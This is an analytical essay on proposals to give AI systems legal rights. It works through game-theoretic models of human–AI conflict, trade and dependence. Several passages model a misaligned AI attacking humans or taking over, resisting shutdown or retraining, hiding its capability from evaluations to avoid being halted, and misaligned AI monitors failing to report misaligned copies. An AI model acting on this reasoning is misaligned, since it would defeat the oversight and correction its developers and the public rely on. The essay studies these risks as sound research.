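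In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and Goldstein, the philosopher who wrote *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argue that the law should give AI systems of roughly human-level ability three rights that companies already have. These are the rights to make contracts, to own property, and to sue those who harm them (a *tort* claim). The purpose is to keep humans safe, and the argument depends only on how AI systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious.

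### Conflict under present law

Salib and Goldstein begin with a game between humans and a *misaligned* AI system, one whose goals differ from the goals people want it to have. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Humans can attack by shutting the system down or retraining it to have other goals. An attack by the AI system is anything it does that permanently stops humans from getting in its way. Both sides have reason to make an attack final, because an opponent that survives may strike back.

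| AI's payoff first | Humans: ignore | Humans: attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: ignore** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| **AI: attack** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein say that the exact numbers don't matter, only how they compare. That is true of this table, but their later steps depend a good deal on the exact numbers.

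Humans attack in this model because a company wants the most useful system possible. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, a replacement with 80 percent overlap is worth more. The company owns all of the system's time, so the system has none left to pursue its own goals. The company also gets most of the benefit of replacing the system, while everyone who might take the company's side shares the danger of retaliation. A company could therefore gain from an attack that was bad for humanity as a whole. Treating humans as one player removes this problem from the model.

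Salib and Goldstein accept that the default game could also be Chicken or an assurance game. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape. Which game applies depends largely on how much each side relies on the other. Suppose the AI system needs power stations and factories that only people can run, so that a lone attack would bring it 2,500 instead of 5,000. It would then keep the peace if humans did. But if humans still gain 5,000 by shutting it down, they will attack, and the system will fight back because 1,000 is better than nothing. Dependence makes peace possible only if humans would also do worse by attacking, and even then each side has to trust the other.

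### Punishment and the right not to be deleted

Salib and Goldstein think that forbidding AI systems from attacking, and punishing those that do, would achieve little. No court would be left to punish a system that attacked and won, and a system that lost would face shutdown, which it already expected if it did nothing. A further penalty can't deter such a system, just as a longer prison term can't deter someone who already faces execution.

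Rights could work where punishment doesn't, because they make peaceful behaviour more rewarding. The simplest is a right not to be deleted or given new goals. Humans could still make the system work for them almost all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it, but they would have to treat it better than they do now. In their example, the right moves 1,500 units from humans to an obedient system:

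| AI's payoff first | Humans: ignore | Humans: exploit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: obey** | 3000, 3000 | 1500, 3500 |
| **AI: attack** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

Exploiting the AI system is the dominant strategy for humans, and the system's best reply is to obey, which gives it 1,500 instead of 1,000. This is Called Bluff, with the AI system as the side that submits. The peace depends on humans exploiting the system. If they became kinder and left it alone, it would do better by attacking them, because it would get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

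The transfer has to be more than 1,000, or the system will fight, and less than 2,000, or humans would rather ignore an obedient system than exploit it. Salib and Goldstein then lower the value of a lone attack from 5,000 to 3,999. The original game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no transfer works, because it would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999. They conclude that a bare right is too fragile to rely on.

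If the two sides can randomise, a bare right loses its effect gradually. Suppose a lone attack is worth 3,999 and the right transfers 1,001 units. No pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, but in the mixed equilibrium the AI system attacks only about 0.2 percent of the time. If a lone attack is worth 3,100, the same transfer leaves the system attacking about 47 percent of the time.

Their stronger objection is that everything the AI system gains from this right comes at humans' expense, so humans always have a reason to withdraw it later. A system that expects this is back in the original game and will attack. The problem gets worse if the system is growing more capable, because humans then have the declining side's motive for preventive war.

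### The contract game

A contract can make both sides better off. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6 and the seller would accept 3. Each side ends up with 3 if both keep the bargain, and with 1 if they don't trade. Without a court, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets nothing, so this too is a Prisoner's Dilemma and nobody trades. If a court can make the cheat pay compensation and costs, a breach leaves each side with 2, so keeping the bargain is best whatever the other side does.

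Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary deals that courts can handle, rather than a contract in which humans and an AI system promise not to attack each other. If either side broke such a contract and won, there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody left to sue. In an ordinary deal, a system might invent a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use for its own goals, and both sides could then make another deal.

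Contracts would be worth little without the other two rights. An AI system that couldn't own property would have no secure claim to its pay. If people could damage it freely, they could threaten it instead of offering it a deal. Salib and Goldstein add that it would need fair hearings in court, but they don't think it would need a vote. Foreign companies can't vote either, yet governments seldom tax them so heavily that their contracts become worthless.

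In the combined game, each side can trade for 3 units a round or attack and end the game. A side that attacks while the other trades gets 5,000 units, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001 units. Salib and Goldstein conclude that two sides that expect to trade for long enough will do better by keeping the peace.

### When trade is worth more than attack

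The figure of 1,667 rounds counts a unit in the distant future the same as a unit today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would, in general, only increase the number of rounds required. This is true for a very patient side. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9995, trade overtakes attack after 3,583 rounds. But trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999 it is worth 3,000, so trade never overtakes attack.

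The chance of shutdown matters here too, because even a perfectly patient system must expect at least 1,667 more rounds on average to prefer trading to attacking. With one deal a day, that is more than four and a half years, while the AI models in the earlier table of retirements were in service for one to two years. With ten deals a day, each still worth 3 units, the system would need to expect only about 167 more days. The result depends on how much trade is worth per year compared with the prize for attacking, and Salib and Goldstein's numbers are only illustrative.

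They also assume that an attack leaves the attacker with a total of 5,000, whenever it happens. If a side trades for 1,000 rounds and then attacks, it ends up with 5,000, as though it had lost the 3,000 it had already earned. If it keeps those earnings instead, it ends up with 8,000. Its past profits then don't affect its choice, because at every point it compares 5,000 with the trade still to come. A system that has traded peacefully for 1,667 rounds has as much reason to attack as it had at the start.

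The proof in their appendix depends on the same assumption. It uses a three-round game in which trade brings 4 units a round and a lone attack brings 10. Three rounds of trade bring 12 units, more than the 10 from a lone attack. But a side that trades twice and attacks in the last round gets 18, 8 from trade and 10 from the attack. Because both sides know which round is last, cooperation breaks down from that round backward. Salib and Goldstein note elsewhere that cooperation requires a game without a fixed end.

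It is also unclear what the 5,000 includes. Salib and Goldstein describe it as everything that survives the conflict, which suggests a stock of resources that the winner takes once. But the winner could also keep earning after the conflict. Each side gets 1 unit a round without trade, so a winner that took over the loser's goods might get 2.

In another respect, the model understates the benefits of trade. Two sides that ignore each other get 3,000 each, but if they trade, their payoffs include only the profits from trade. If they also keep the 3,000, trade needs to provide only the remaining 2,000.

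| What the comparison counts | Lowest δ | Rounds of trade a side must expect on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from attack against trade alone | 0.9994 | 1,667 |
| The same, but trading sides also keep 3,000 | 0.9985 | 667 |
| 5,000 plus 1 unit a round for the winner, against trade alone | 0.9996 | 2,500 |
| 5,000 plus 2 units a round for the winner, against trade alone | 0.9998 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 plus 3 units a round for the winner, against trade alone | None is enough | None is enough |

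The last three rows matter most for a very patient side. It will keep trading only if it earns more each round with the other side than it could earn alone. For an AI system, that depends on whether human work and resources stay valuable to it.

### Trust in the trading game

Salib and Goldstein point out that if trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, the game becomes an assurance game, in which peace and war are both equilibria.

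They argue that cooperation is the rational choice because it is much more rewarding and also *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric game with two moves, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose move has the higher average payoff against an opponent equally likely to make either move. That move is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do.

If trade is worth V units, a side that trades with an opponent equally likely to trade or attack expects V/2. A side that attacks expects the average of 5,000 and 1,000, which is 3,000. Trade is therefore risk-dominant only if V is above 6,000. If gains from trade are the only benefit counted, this requires more than 2,000 rounds without discounting, or a discount factor δ above 0.9995 if trade goes on forever.

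| Value of trade to each side | How sure a side must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 5,500 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 7,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

After 1,667 rounds, when trade first yields more than attack, peace would need almost perfect trust. In the appendix's three-round game, trade and attack both average 6 against an opponent equally likely to do either, so neither is risk-dominant, although Salib and Goldstein say that trade is.

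They recognise that trust could fail when the payoffs are close, and they give the law a second role here. Even if legal rights didn't change what either side gained from trade, they would show the AI system that humans understood those gains and meant to pursue them. Millions of judges, police officers and company managers also follow the law, so even a judge who favoured AI contracts would be unlikely to enforce one against the written law.

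Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, want humans to loosen their control gradually as AI systems mature, and eventually to negotiate with them. They replace Nash equilibrium with other definitions of a stable outcome, including the *Berge equilibrium*, in which each player makes the move that is best for the other. Peace is a Berge equilibrium even in Salib and Goldstein's default game, because each side gives the other 3,000 by ignoring it and at most 1,000 by attacking it. But players will only choose this way if they have goodwill toward each other, which a misaligned system may lack.

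Another of their concepts, the *correlated equilibrium*, fits the legal argument better. Both players see the same signal, such as a traffic light, and neither gains by ignoring it if the other obeys it. A law granting contract rights could be such a signal in the trading game. The law could not bring peace in the default game, because attacking is better there whatever the signal.

### A stronger AI side

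Salib and Goldstein give both sides the same payoffs in the default and trading games, though they note that unequal resources could change the results. They also limit their argument to AI systems of "moderate power". Humans can reliably control a low-power system, and a high-power system could reliably overpower humans. A moderate-power system has some chance of winning a war but also a real chance of losing.

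That is a wide range, and a system near the top of it would expect to do much better in war than humans would. Suppose open war is worth 2,500 to the AI system and 200 to humans, and nothing else changes:

| AI's payoff first | Humans: ignore | Humans: attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: ignore** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| **AI: attack** | 5000, 0 | 2500, 200 |

Both sides still have Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. The first step to fail is the bare right not to be deleted. Humans would have to give the system more than 2,500 of the 5,000 units to keep it obedient, but they would want to keep more than 3,000 for themselves. This step fails once war is worth more than 2,000 to the system. If war is worth more than 3,000 to it, the system has Deadlock preferences and no longer wants even an equal peace without trade.

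The trading step holds up better when one side is stronger. It compares trade with a lone attack, which was already worth 5,000 when the sides were equal. Even if the AI system could conquer humans without destroying anything, it would get only the 6,000 units that exist, so it would need 2,000 rounds of trade to match that instead of 1,667. The system could also ask for better terms. If it got 4 units from each deal and humans got 2, it would need only 1,250 rounds to match an attack worth 5,000. Humans would need 2,500 rounds if their own attack were still worth 5,000, but it would probably be worth less against a stronger opponent.

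However, the two sides now need different levels of trust. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, equal sides each need to be 50 percent sure that the other will trade. In the unequal table, the AI system must be at least 71 percent sure that humans will trade, while humans need to be only 17 percent sure of the system. The stronger side needs more reassurance because war is a better alternative for it than for the weaker side. Rights that would reassure an equal might therefore not be enough for a system that expects to win.

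### Evidence that trade reduces violence

Salib and Goldstein support their model with evidence about people and states. They cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But peace could also lead to trade, since countries that expect peace have more reason to trade.

Saumitra Jha reported in 2013 that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. This suggests that the effects of trade can last a long time, but these cities may have differed from others in ways that also made them more peaceful. Jha and Moses Shayo avoided this problem in a 2019 randomised trial. They gave some Israelis the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares, which made them more likely to vote for peace.

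The trial measured votes rather than violence, and only on one side of the conflict. Its relevance to AI is mainly in how people might behave. People who earned money from dealing with AI systems might oppose a government or company that wanted to shut those systems down, which would make a promise of rights easier to believe. The trial gives much less reason to expect AI systems to become more peaceful, since they might not respond to a financial stake as people do. Communities that trade with each other also have similar needs and abilities, and neither can usually expect to replace the other's work entirely.

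Salib and Goldstein use the Portuguese Inquisition to show how a valuable trading group can still be attacked. The Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, seized their assets and used the money to find more victims. This hurt the whole country's trade, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones. But the king and the nobility could do little to stop it, because the Inquisition was largely independent and profited from each seizure.

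They use the case to show why traders need protection from violence. The case also weakens the assumption that humans will act as one player. A company that could seize an AI system's savings might do so even if everyone else lost more from the end of trade than the company gained from the seizure.

### Whether rights would make AI systems too powerful

A system that can earn money can spend it on weapons, political influence, or research to make itself more capable, so rights meant to prevent a war could help the AI side win one. Salib and Goldstein reply that they expect rights to make little difference to a low-power system, because humans could still control it, and none to a high-power system, which could already defeat humans. For a moderate-power system, they argue that war is practically certain without rights, so at worst, granting rights would only delay it.

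Delaying a war can leave humans in a weaker position, though. Suppose humans would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 5 percent chance after the system had grown rich. If survival is all that matters, granting rights is better only if it has at least a 47 percent chance of preventing war permanently. If humans would have a 90 percent chance of winning now, that figure rises to 89 percent. Counting the damage from fighting now would strengthen the case for rights. But these figures also depend on war being certain without rights, as it is in the default game. If the real game were an assurance game from the start, peace might have been possible without making the system richer.

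Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make matters worse if a moderate-power system used them to become a high-power one, so they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid a system from improving its own abilities without human oversight or investing in weapons, and it could require the system to record how it uses its computing power. Punishment can work because a system with property and contracts has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much a breach helped the system gain power, since the breach might do no immediate harm.

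They would also withhold some rights that people have. A right to privacy would let an AI system hide its strength, which would make bargaining harder. A right to reproduce would let it create a vast number of copies quickly, and those copies might act together.

Humans could also make an attack less rewarding for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a way to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI systems much more than people. In their default game, if an off-switch had a 40 percent chance of stopping a lone attack and leaving the attacker with nothing, the attack would be worth 3,000 to the system, the same as peace. With a more reliable switch, the system would prefer peace even without trade, as long as it trusted humans not to attack. But humans could still gain 5,000 by attacking, so the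 system would still have reason to fear them.

Salib and Goldstein want to grant AI systems rights early, before the systems are dangerous. Humans could simply take everything a weak system produces, so if they trade with it instead, they give up something they could have kept, and later systems would have better reason to trust them. Such rights might seem hard to take back, but Salib and Goldstein expect that people would quickly unite to override them if an AI system attempted a takeover. That makes early rights less risky for humans but also less reassuring to AI systems. A peaceful system could lose its rights because of what another system did, and it would have to allow for that when deciding whether to trade or attack.

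## How large a gap in capability cooperation can survive

Trade can keep the peace between humans and AI systems only while each side has something the other wants to buy. Economists' standard argument is that a trading partner can be worse at everything and still be worth paying, so a system that did every job better than people might still have reason to hire them.

### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills her clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. She would lose $500 in fees by doing it herself, so she hires the slower accountant. The $500 is her *opportunity cost*, the value of what she gives up by doing the return. The accountant's opportunity cost is lower, which gives the accountant a *comparative advantage* in tax returns. According to Econlib's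 *AI and Comparative Advantage*, David Ricardo first formalised the idea in 1817.

The economics writer Noah Smith applied the principle of comparative advantage to AI in his essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task. In his example, an AI system uses a certain amount of computing power to give a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. The same computing power would produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, so it makes sense to use the AI as an engineer and leave the appointment to the doctor, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

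The argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. Smith says this limit is computing power, which AI systems need and human brains don't. Some readers objected that computing would become too cheap to matter. He replied that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it, so the opportunity cost of using AI for minor tasks would keep rising.

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at everything, including repairing its own computers. But any computing power it uses to steer repair robots is unavailable for finding primes, so it may prefer to trade with people for the repairs, perhaps offering the formula for a vaccine. Because there are infinitely many primes, the system will always have a better use for its computing power than repairs.

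Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this system can use an hour of computing to find 100 primes or to repair 10 server racks, and that a person can repair 2 racks in an hour. The system could find 10 primes in the time it takes to repair one rack, so it would trade up to 20 primes for an hour of human work. If it becomes ten times better at finding primes and no better at repairs, it would trade up to 200. Salib and Goldstein have this case in mind when they argue that greater capability tends to make trade with humans more valuable.

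But if the system becomes ten times better at both tasks, an hour of human work is still worth only 20 primes, while an hour of computing now finds 1,000. The person still has the comparative advantage, but an hour of their work is now worth 2 percent of what the system produces in an hour, down from 20 percent.

### Low wages and scarce energy

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a living. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of their current wages.

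Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed when motor vehicles arrived. Smith explains that horses needed urban land for stables and people to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses. For humans and AI systems, the scarce resource could be energy. If more energy can readily be turned into more computing, it could become profitable to let people starve and use the energy to run more AI systems.

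In the server rack example, a person repairs 2 racks an hour. Suppose the energy needed to support that person for an hour could instead run enough chips to repair 3 racks. The system would then gain more by taking the energy than by hiring the person, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in repairs.

Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit on computing. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little over the long run, so other bottlenecks must explain the increase. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that good jobs for humans are possible but not certain, and favoured laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need.

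Salib and Goldstein make the same exception for energy. They suggest that a very capable system might solve the energy problem itself by building fusion reactors, and that a shortage of chips would then make human work worth buying again. But the system could just as well build chip factories until energy ran short, so greater capability doesn't clearly help humans.

Smith also assumes that humans own the AI systems and collect the profits. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, AI systems would own property and keep what they earn. People would then rely more on their wages and on what they already own, so a fall in the value of human work would hurt them more.

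### Peace that leaves humans worse off

Whether humans and AI systems keep trading is a different question from whether humans do well out of it. Mohseni separates two benchmarks that discussions of peace and trade tend to treat as one. The *no-interaction baseline* is how well each side would do if the other didn't exist. For humans, this is life before AI. The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if bargaining fails.

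Bargaining guarantees a side only its disagreement point, which a strong opponent can push far below the baseline. In the 100-unit example at p = 0.9, the weaker side starts with 50 units but expects only 8 from war, and every deal in the bargaining range leaves it with between 8 and 28. Such a deal is peaceful and efficient, but it leaves the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met.

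If bargaining broke down and AI systems stopped cooperating, they could outbid people for land, energy and materials without starting a war. People would then have less than they had before AI.

In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship between two species that benefits both. Mohseni applies the term to humans and AI systems when both do better than they would without interacting, and asks when such a relationship can last if the AI systems don't care about humans.

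### What an indifferent AI system would give up

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans need a share x to be as well off as they were before AI. This share can be well below 1 because AI makes resources more productive for humans. If resources become four times as productive, humans need only a quarter of them, so x = 0.25.

The AI system's output depends on two other numbers:

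- θ is its independence from humans, from 0 to 1. With all the resources and no human help, it produces a fraction θ of what the same resources would yield with human help.
- c is the cost humans can impose on it if bargaining fails, as a fraction of that same full output.

If the system cooperates and leaves humans the share x, it produces 1 − x of its full output. If bargaining fails, it produces θ and loses c, which leaves θ − c. It prefers the deal when 1 − x is greater than θ − c, or

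x < 1 − θ + c.

An AI system that doesn't care about humans will therefore give up at most 1 − θ + c. The table uses x = 0.25 and assumes that humans need less than this to keep working.

| Independence (θ) | Cost humans can impose (c) | Most the AI system would give up | Can humans get 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes, and both sides gain |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes, but only because of the threat |
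| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes, but only because of the threat |

When θ = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the AI system keeps 0.75 under the deal, which is more than the 0.7 it would get if bargaining failed but less than the 0.8 it could produce if humans didn't exist. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism. The deal is also less secure than one that benefits both sides, because the system would gain by finding a way to disarm humans.

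A fully independent system (θ = 1) gains nothing from human help, so only a threat can protect humans. To secure their quarter of the resources, humans must be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the system could produce.

Capability doesn't appear in the condition. A system that becomes ten times as productive gains ten times as much from human help, but also does ten times as well without it. Comparative advantage therefore isn't enough to sustain cooperation. It implies only that θ is below 1, but humans need 1 − θ to be larger than x if they can't inflict any losses.

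Capability matters if it changes θ or c, and Mohseni assumes that it changes both to humans' disadvantage. Suppose humans could destroy 10 units of the AI system's output. If the system could produce 30 units, c would be 0.33. If it could produce 1,000, c would be only 0.01, although humans would be no weaker than before. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might set up a "dead hand", an automatic mechanism that would destroy resources AI systems value if the systems took over. In Mohseni's model this would raise c, but the mechanism would have to destroy more as the systems became more productive to keep c from falling.

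The condition shows that a good enough deal exists, but not that humans will get it. Suppose humans need a 0.05 share to keep working and would lose 80 percent of what they had before AI if bargaining broke down. A system that could dictate terms would offer them only 0.05. Under the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, they would then have 29 percent of their welfare before AI, even if the system depended on them completely.

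Mohseni also considers an example in which the AI system's independence and bargaining power grow together and humans need a third of the resources. A deal that gives humans a third remains possible until the system is about 67 percent independent, but the deal they actually get gives them less once the system is about 34 percent independent.

### Leverage that belongs to only some humans

Competition affects who gets the gains from trade. If several AI systems need human help and only one can have it, they bid the human share up, though never above 1 − θ. If several groups of humans can supply the same help, competition among them lowers that share.

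Suppose any of ten towns could maintain a data centre for an AI system, and the work is worth 30 units to it. A town without the contract has 5 units. If one town asks for 12, another will offer to do the work for 11, and the bidding continues until the winner gets no more than 5. Mohseni shows that identical suppliers end up with only what they would have had without a deal (their disagreement points), however much the AI system needs them. They can avoid this only by bargaining together, as a trade union does.

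Control over AI chips gives leverage to the people who have it, but it may do little for everyone else. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5 percent of the population controls the computing that the AI system depends on. This group stays above its old standard of living until the system is 92 percent independent, even if the system doesn't care about humans at all. To do the same, the other 95 percent need the system to care a great deal about them when it is only half independent, because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose. If they matched the small group on both, they wouldn't need the system to care about them at that stage either.

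### How much care replaces dependence

Once an AI system no longer needs humans and they have no way to harm its interests, it will leave them enough resources only if it cares about them. In Mohseni's model, alignment (α) is the weight the system gives to human welfare, and 1 − α is the weight it gives to its own goal. Capability (κ) is how much of that goal it achieves per unit of resources.

Leaving humans the share x costs the system κx of its own goal. It brings them their welfare before AI, which is 0.632 in the units of the model. The system does better by leaving them this share than by leaving them nothing if 0.632α is greater than (1 − α)κx. So α must be at least

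κx/(κx + 0.632).

That is the minimum under any kind of bargaining. If the system can dictate terms, it considers each bit of resources separately and keeps whatever is worth more to it than to humans, after weighting. Humans then get everything they need only if the system finds even the last bit worth giving up, which requires more alignment.

| Capability (κ), with x = 0.25 | Minimum α under any bargaining | α needed if the AI system dictates terms |
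|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These values depend on the model's units for human welfare and the system's goal, so 0.98 has no meaning by itself. Mohseni relies only on the trend, in which the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

The trend depends on the *premise of insatiable goals*, which is that as AI systems become more capable, the value to them of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to its value to humans. Searching for prime numbers is an insatiable goal. A system that wanted to prove one particular theorem would have a satiable one, because it would have no use for more resources once it had the proof. Forethought's proposal to train AI systems to value each additional dollar less would also make the premise less likely to hold.

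The premise can also fail if AI makes resources more useful to humans as fast as it makes them more useful to itself. When both kinds of productivity are equal and grow together, a system that dictates terms needs an α of about 0.73 no matter how capable it becomes. Mohseni also solved the model for some 16,000 combinations of its parameters. When the value of the system's goal grew with its capability, about 42 percent of the combinations required an α of 0.9 or more, and none did when that value didn't grow.

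An insatiable goal therefore gives the prime-finding system a reason to hire people, because its own computing time is so valuable, but also a reason to take their land and energy. The system will keep people only if their work adds more to its output than it could produce with the resources they use.

### Would an AI system with no need of humans harm them?

Matthew Barnett, who supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal, doubts that independent AI systems would have much reason to harm humans. In the comments on his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argued that as humans lose influence, they become easier to harm, but others also have less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely obstruct anyone else's plans. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

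Barnett recognised that wild animals are a less comforting comparison, because people destroy their habitats without hostility, simply to get the land. He expected humans to fare better because they can negotiate agreements and might use technology to enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also protect less capable agents because they could one day be the less capable ones themselves.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that AI systems that don't care about humans would all gain by agreeing to take what humans own. Humans could offer them a bargain, but the terms would get worse for humans as the AI side stood to lose less from war and humans had less to give. The best deal humans could get might eventually be a painless death in return for not resisting. He also thought Barnett overestimated how far laws can restrain agents that don't care about the rules themselves. Most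 people follow social norms without calculating whether they would gain by breaking them, and such people serve as the police officers and judges who enforce the law.

Barnett answered that even if AI systems extorted wealth from humans, people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would produce so much more. He thought many people could still retire comfortably. Mohseni's distinction between the two benchmarks applies to this claim. A larger economy makes it cheaper to keep people comfortable, but it doesn't give an indifferent system any reason to do so.

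Mohseni agrees with Barnett about the case where AI systems can get what they want without taking anything humans have, because humans then lose nothing if bargaining fails. Their disagreement is about whether AI systems will want resources that humans now hold. Systems with insatiable goals would want them, but systems with modest goals might not, and Barnett's argument is much stronger for modest systems.

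Humans may also value being able to correct AI systems, not only being comfortable. If so, they need some alignment even from a system with modest goals, because correction could stop it from achieving them. The more effective human oversight is, the more the system must care about people to accept it. Suppose a system can dictate terms and would achieve its goal completely unless corrected, and control makes up 20 percent of people's welfare. By Mohseni's formula, the system will accept full human control only if α is at least 0.33 when the chance of correction is 10 percent, and at least 0.71 when the chance is 50 percent.

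### Stopping in time

Humans might avoid this by halting AI development while AI systems still need them. Mohseni models this choice with a two-period model. After the first period, humans can stop development and keep the current agreement, or let development continue and bargain with a more capable and independent system. They stop if they expect the later agreement to be worse for them.

Stopping can be wasteful, because the more capable system might have produced enough to make both sides better off. Humans may stop anyway, because they face the commitment problem of a declining power. A binding promise to share the gains would solve it, and Mohseni argues for arranging one early. Later, the system would have more power over the promise's terms and might outwit whoever enforced them.

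A somewhat aligned system can make this problem worse. Mohseni analyzed one case across many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. With no alignment, humans stopped wastefully in 65 percent of the combinations. With alignment (α) at 0.8, they did so in 86 percent, because the first agreement was so good for them that they had more to lose by going on. The figure fell to 43 percent at 0.99 and reached zero only at about 0.998.

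People also have to know when to stop developing an AI system, and the system may have reason to hide how capable it is. Suppose humans stop developing any system they know is highly capable. If an evaluation would catch a system hiding its abilities 30 percent of the time, and continued development is worth 100 units to it, hiding gains it 70 units on average. Hiding is then worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 70 units. In Mohseni's model, every highly capable system then hides, whether or not it is aligned. People can therefore learn little about a system's capability from a low score, and nothing about its alignment from catching it hiding.

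This result holds only if highly capable systems are fairly rare, because otherwise humans would distrust low scores. It also assumes that aligned systems value their own continuation as much as misaligned ones do. A system that cared about human welfare but accepted being halted would have no reason to hide its capability, so developers could weaken the result by training systems to have that attitude. Mohseni recommends against halting systems based on capability alone, because that rule penalises every capable system for being honest.

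### Which AI systems spread

Even if developers build an aligned system, they will copy and modify it, and some versions will spread faster than others. Mohseni assumes that a version grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned version leaves a share for humans, while a misaligned version keeps everything unless someone catches it. Misaligned versions therefore spread faster if the expected penalty for being caught is smaller than the share that aligned versions give up.

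Suppose aligned versions leave humans 25 percent of resources. If monitors catch 60 percent of misaligned versions and take half the resources of those caught, the expected penalty is 30 percent, and misaligned versions die out. If monitors catch only 40 percent, it falls to 20 percent, and misaligned versions take over.

The danger is greater if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors won't report misaligned versions. Suppose monitors would catch 60 percent of misaligned versions if all the monitors were aligned. Aligned versions still win if less than about 17 percent of the population is misaligned. Above that, too few monitors report misaligned versions, and misaligned versions take over completely. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

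One generous AI system can't make up for the rest. Its gifts to humans also satisfy every other system that cares about humans, so those systems have less reason to give. If systems grow by keeping resources, the generous ones also shrink as a share of the economy. In Mohseni's model, a single system that cares too little is enough to eventually reduce the human share to x or below.

The assumption about growth may not hold, because developers now decide which versions to train, copy and retire. Mohseni counts retirement by a developer as a penalty, and losing a customer would count as one too. These penalties protect people only if developers and customers can recognise misalignment and are willing to act on it, and a customer who is happy with a product may not care whether it harms others.

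### Partnerships in nature

Biologists have found similar penalties in mutualisms between species. Some plants, such as soybeans, get nitrogen from bacteria that live in their roots. When the bacteria stop supplying it, the plant reduces their oxygen. The plant can do this because it controls something the bacteria depend on. Humans similarly need leverage over AI systems to penalise the misaligned ones.

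Partnerships often break down when one side stops needing the other. Almost all complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that once lived independently. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the work it still needed from them. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

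Some very unequal partnerships have lasted a long time, but Mohseni argues that this is because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, which put the host in control. Farm animals survive in large numbers, but farmers decide how they live and breed. If AI systems were the stronger partner, humans would be in the position of the farm animals.

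Unlike bacteria or horses, humans can foresee their replacement and make rules to prevent it, but only if they act while others still depend on them.

### Human leverage in 2026

For now, AI systems depend heavily on people. They need computing power to pursue any goal, and Salib and Goldstein note that humans own all the computers. People are also still far better at most tasks that involve handling complicated physical objects, including folding laundry. Salib and Goldstein don't expect this division of labour to last very long, because companies are investing heavily in robots and self-driving vehicles.

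Humans can also put AI systems at a disadvantage. Developers regularly retire models, and the models have no legal means of resisting. But the power to switch off one model is much weaker than the power to halt the transition that Mohseni describes. A developer that stops alone can't prevent its competitors from building the more capable system, so humans can halt the transition only if companies or governments act together.

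Governments may find it easier to limit the resources AI development uses than to judge how capable each system is. Smith mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a hard cap on data centres, but Smith prefers laws that protect the land and energy people need. Such limits apply equally to a system that hides its abilities. They would also slow the growth of AI's output, so the losses humans can impose would shrink more slowly relative to that output.

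Mohseni recommends tracking both how capable AI systems are and how much they still depend on people for labour, chips and power. Two developments would end this dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing, from raw materials to finished data centres.
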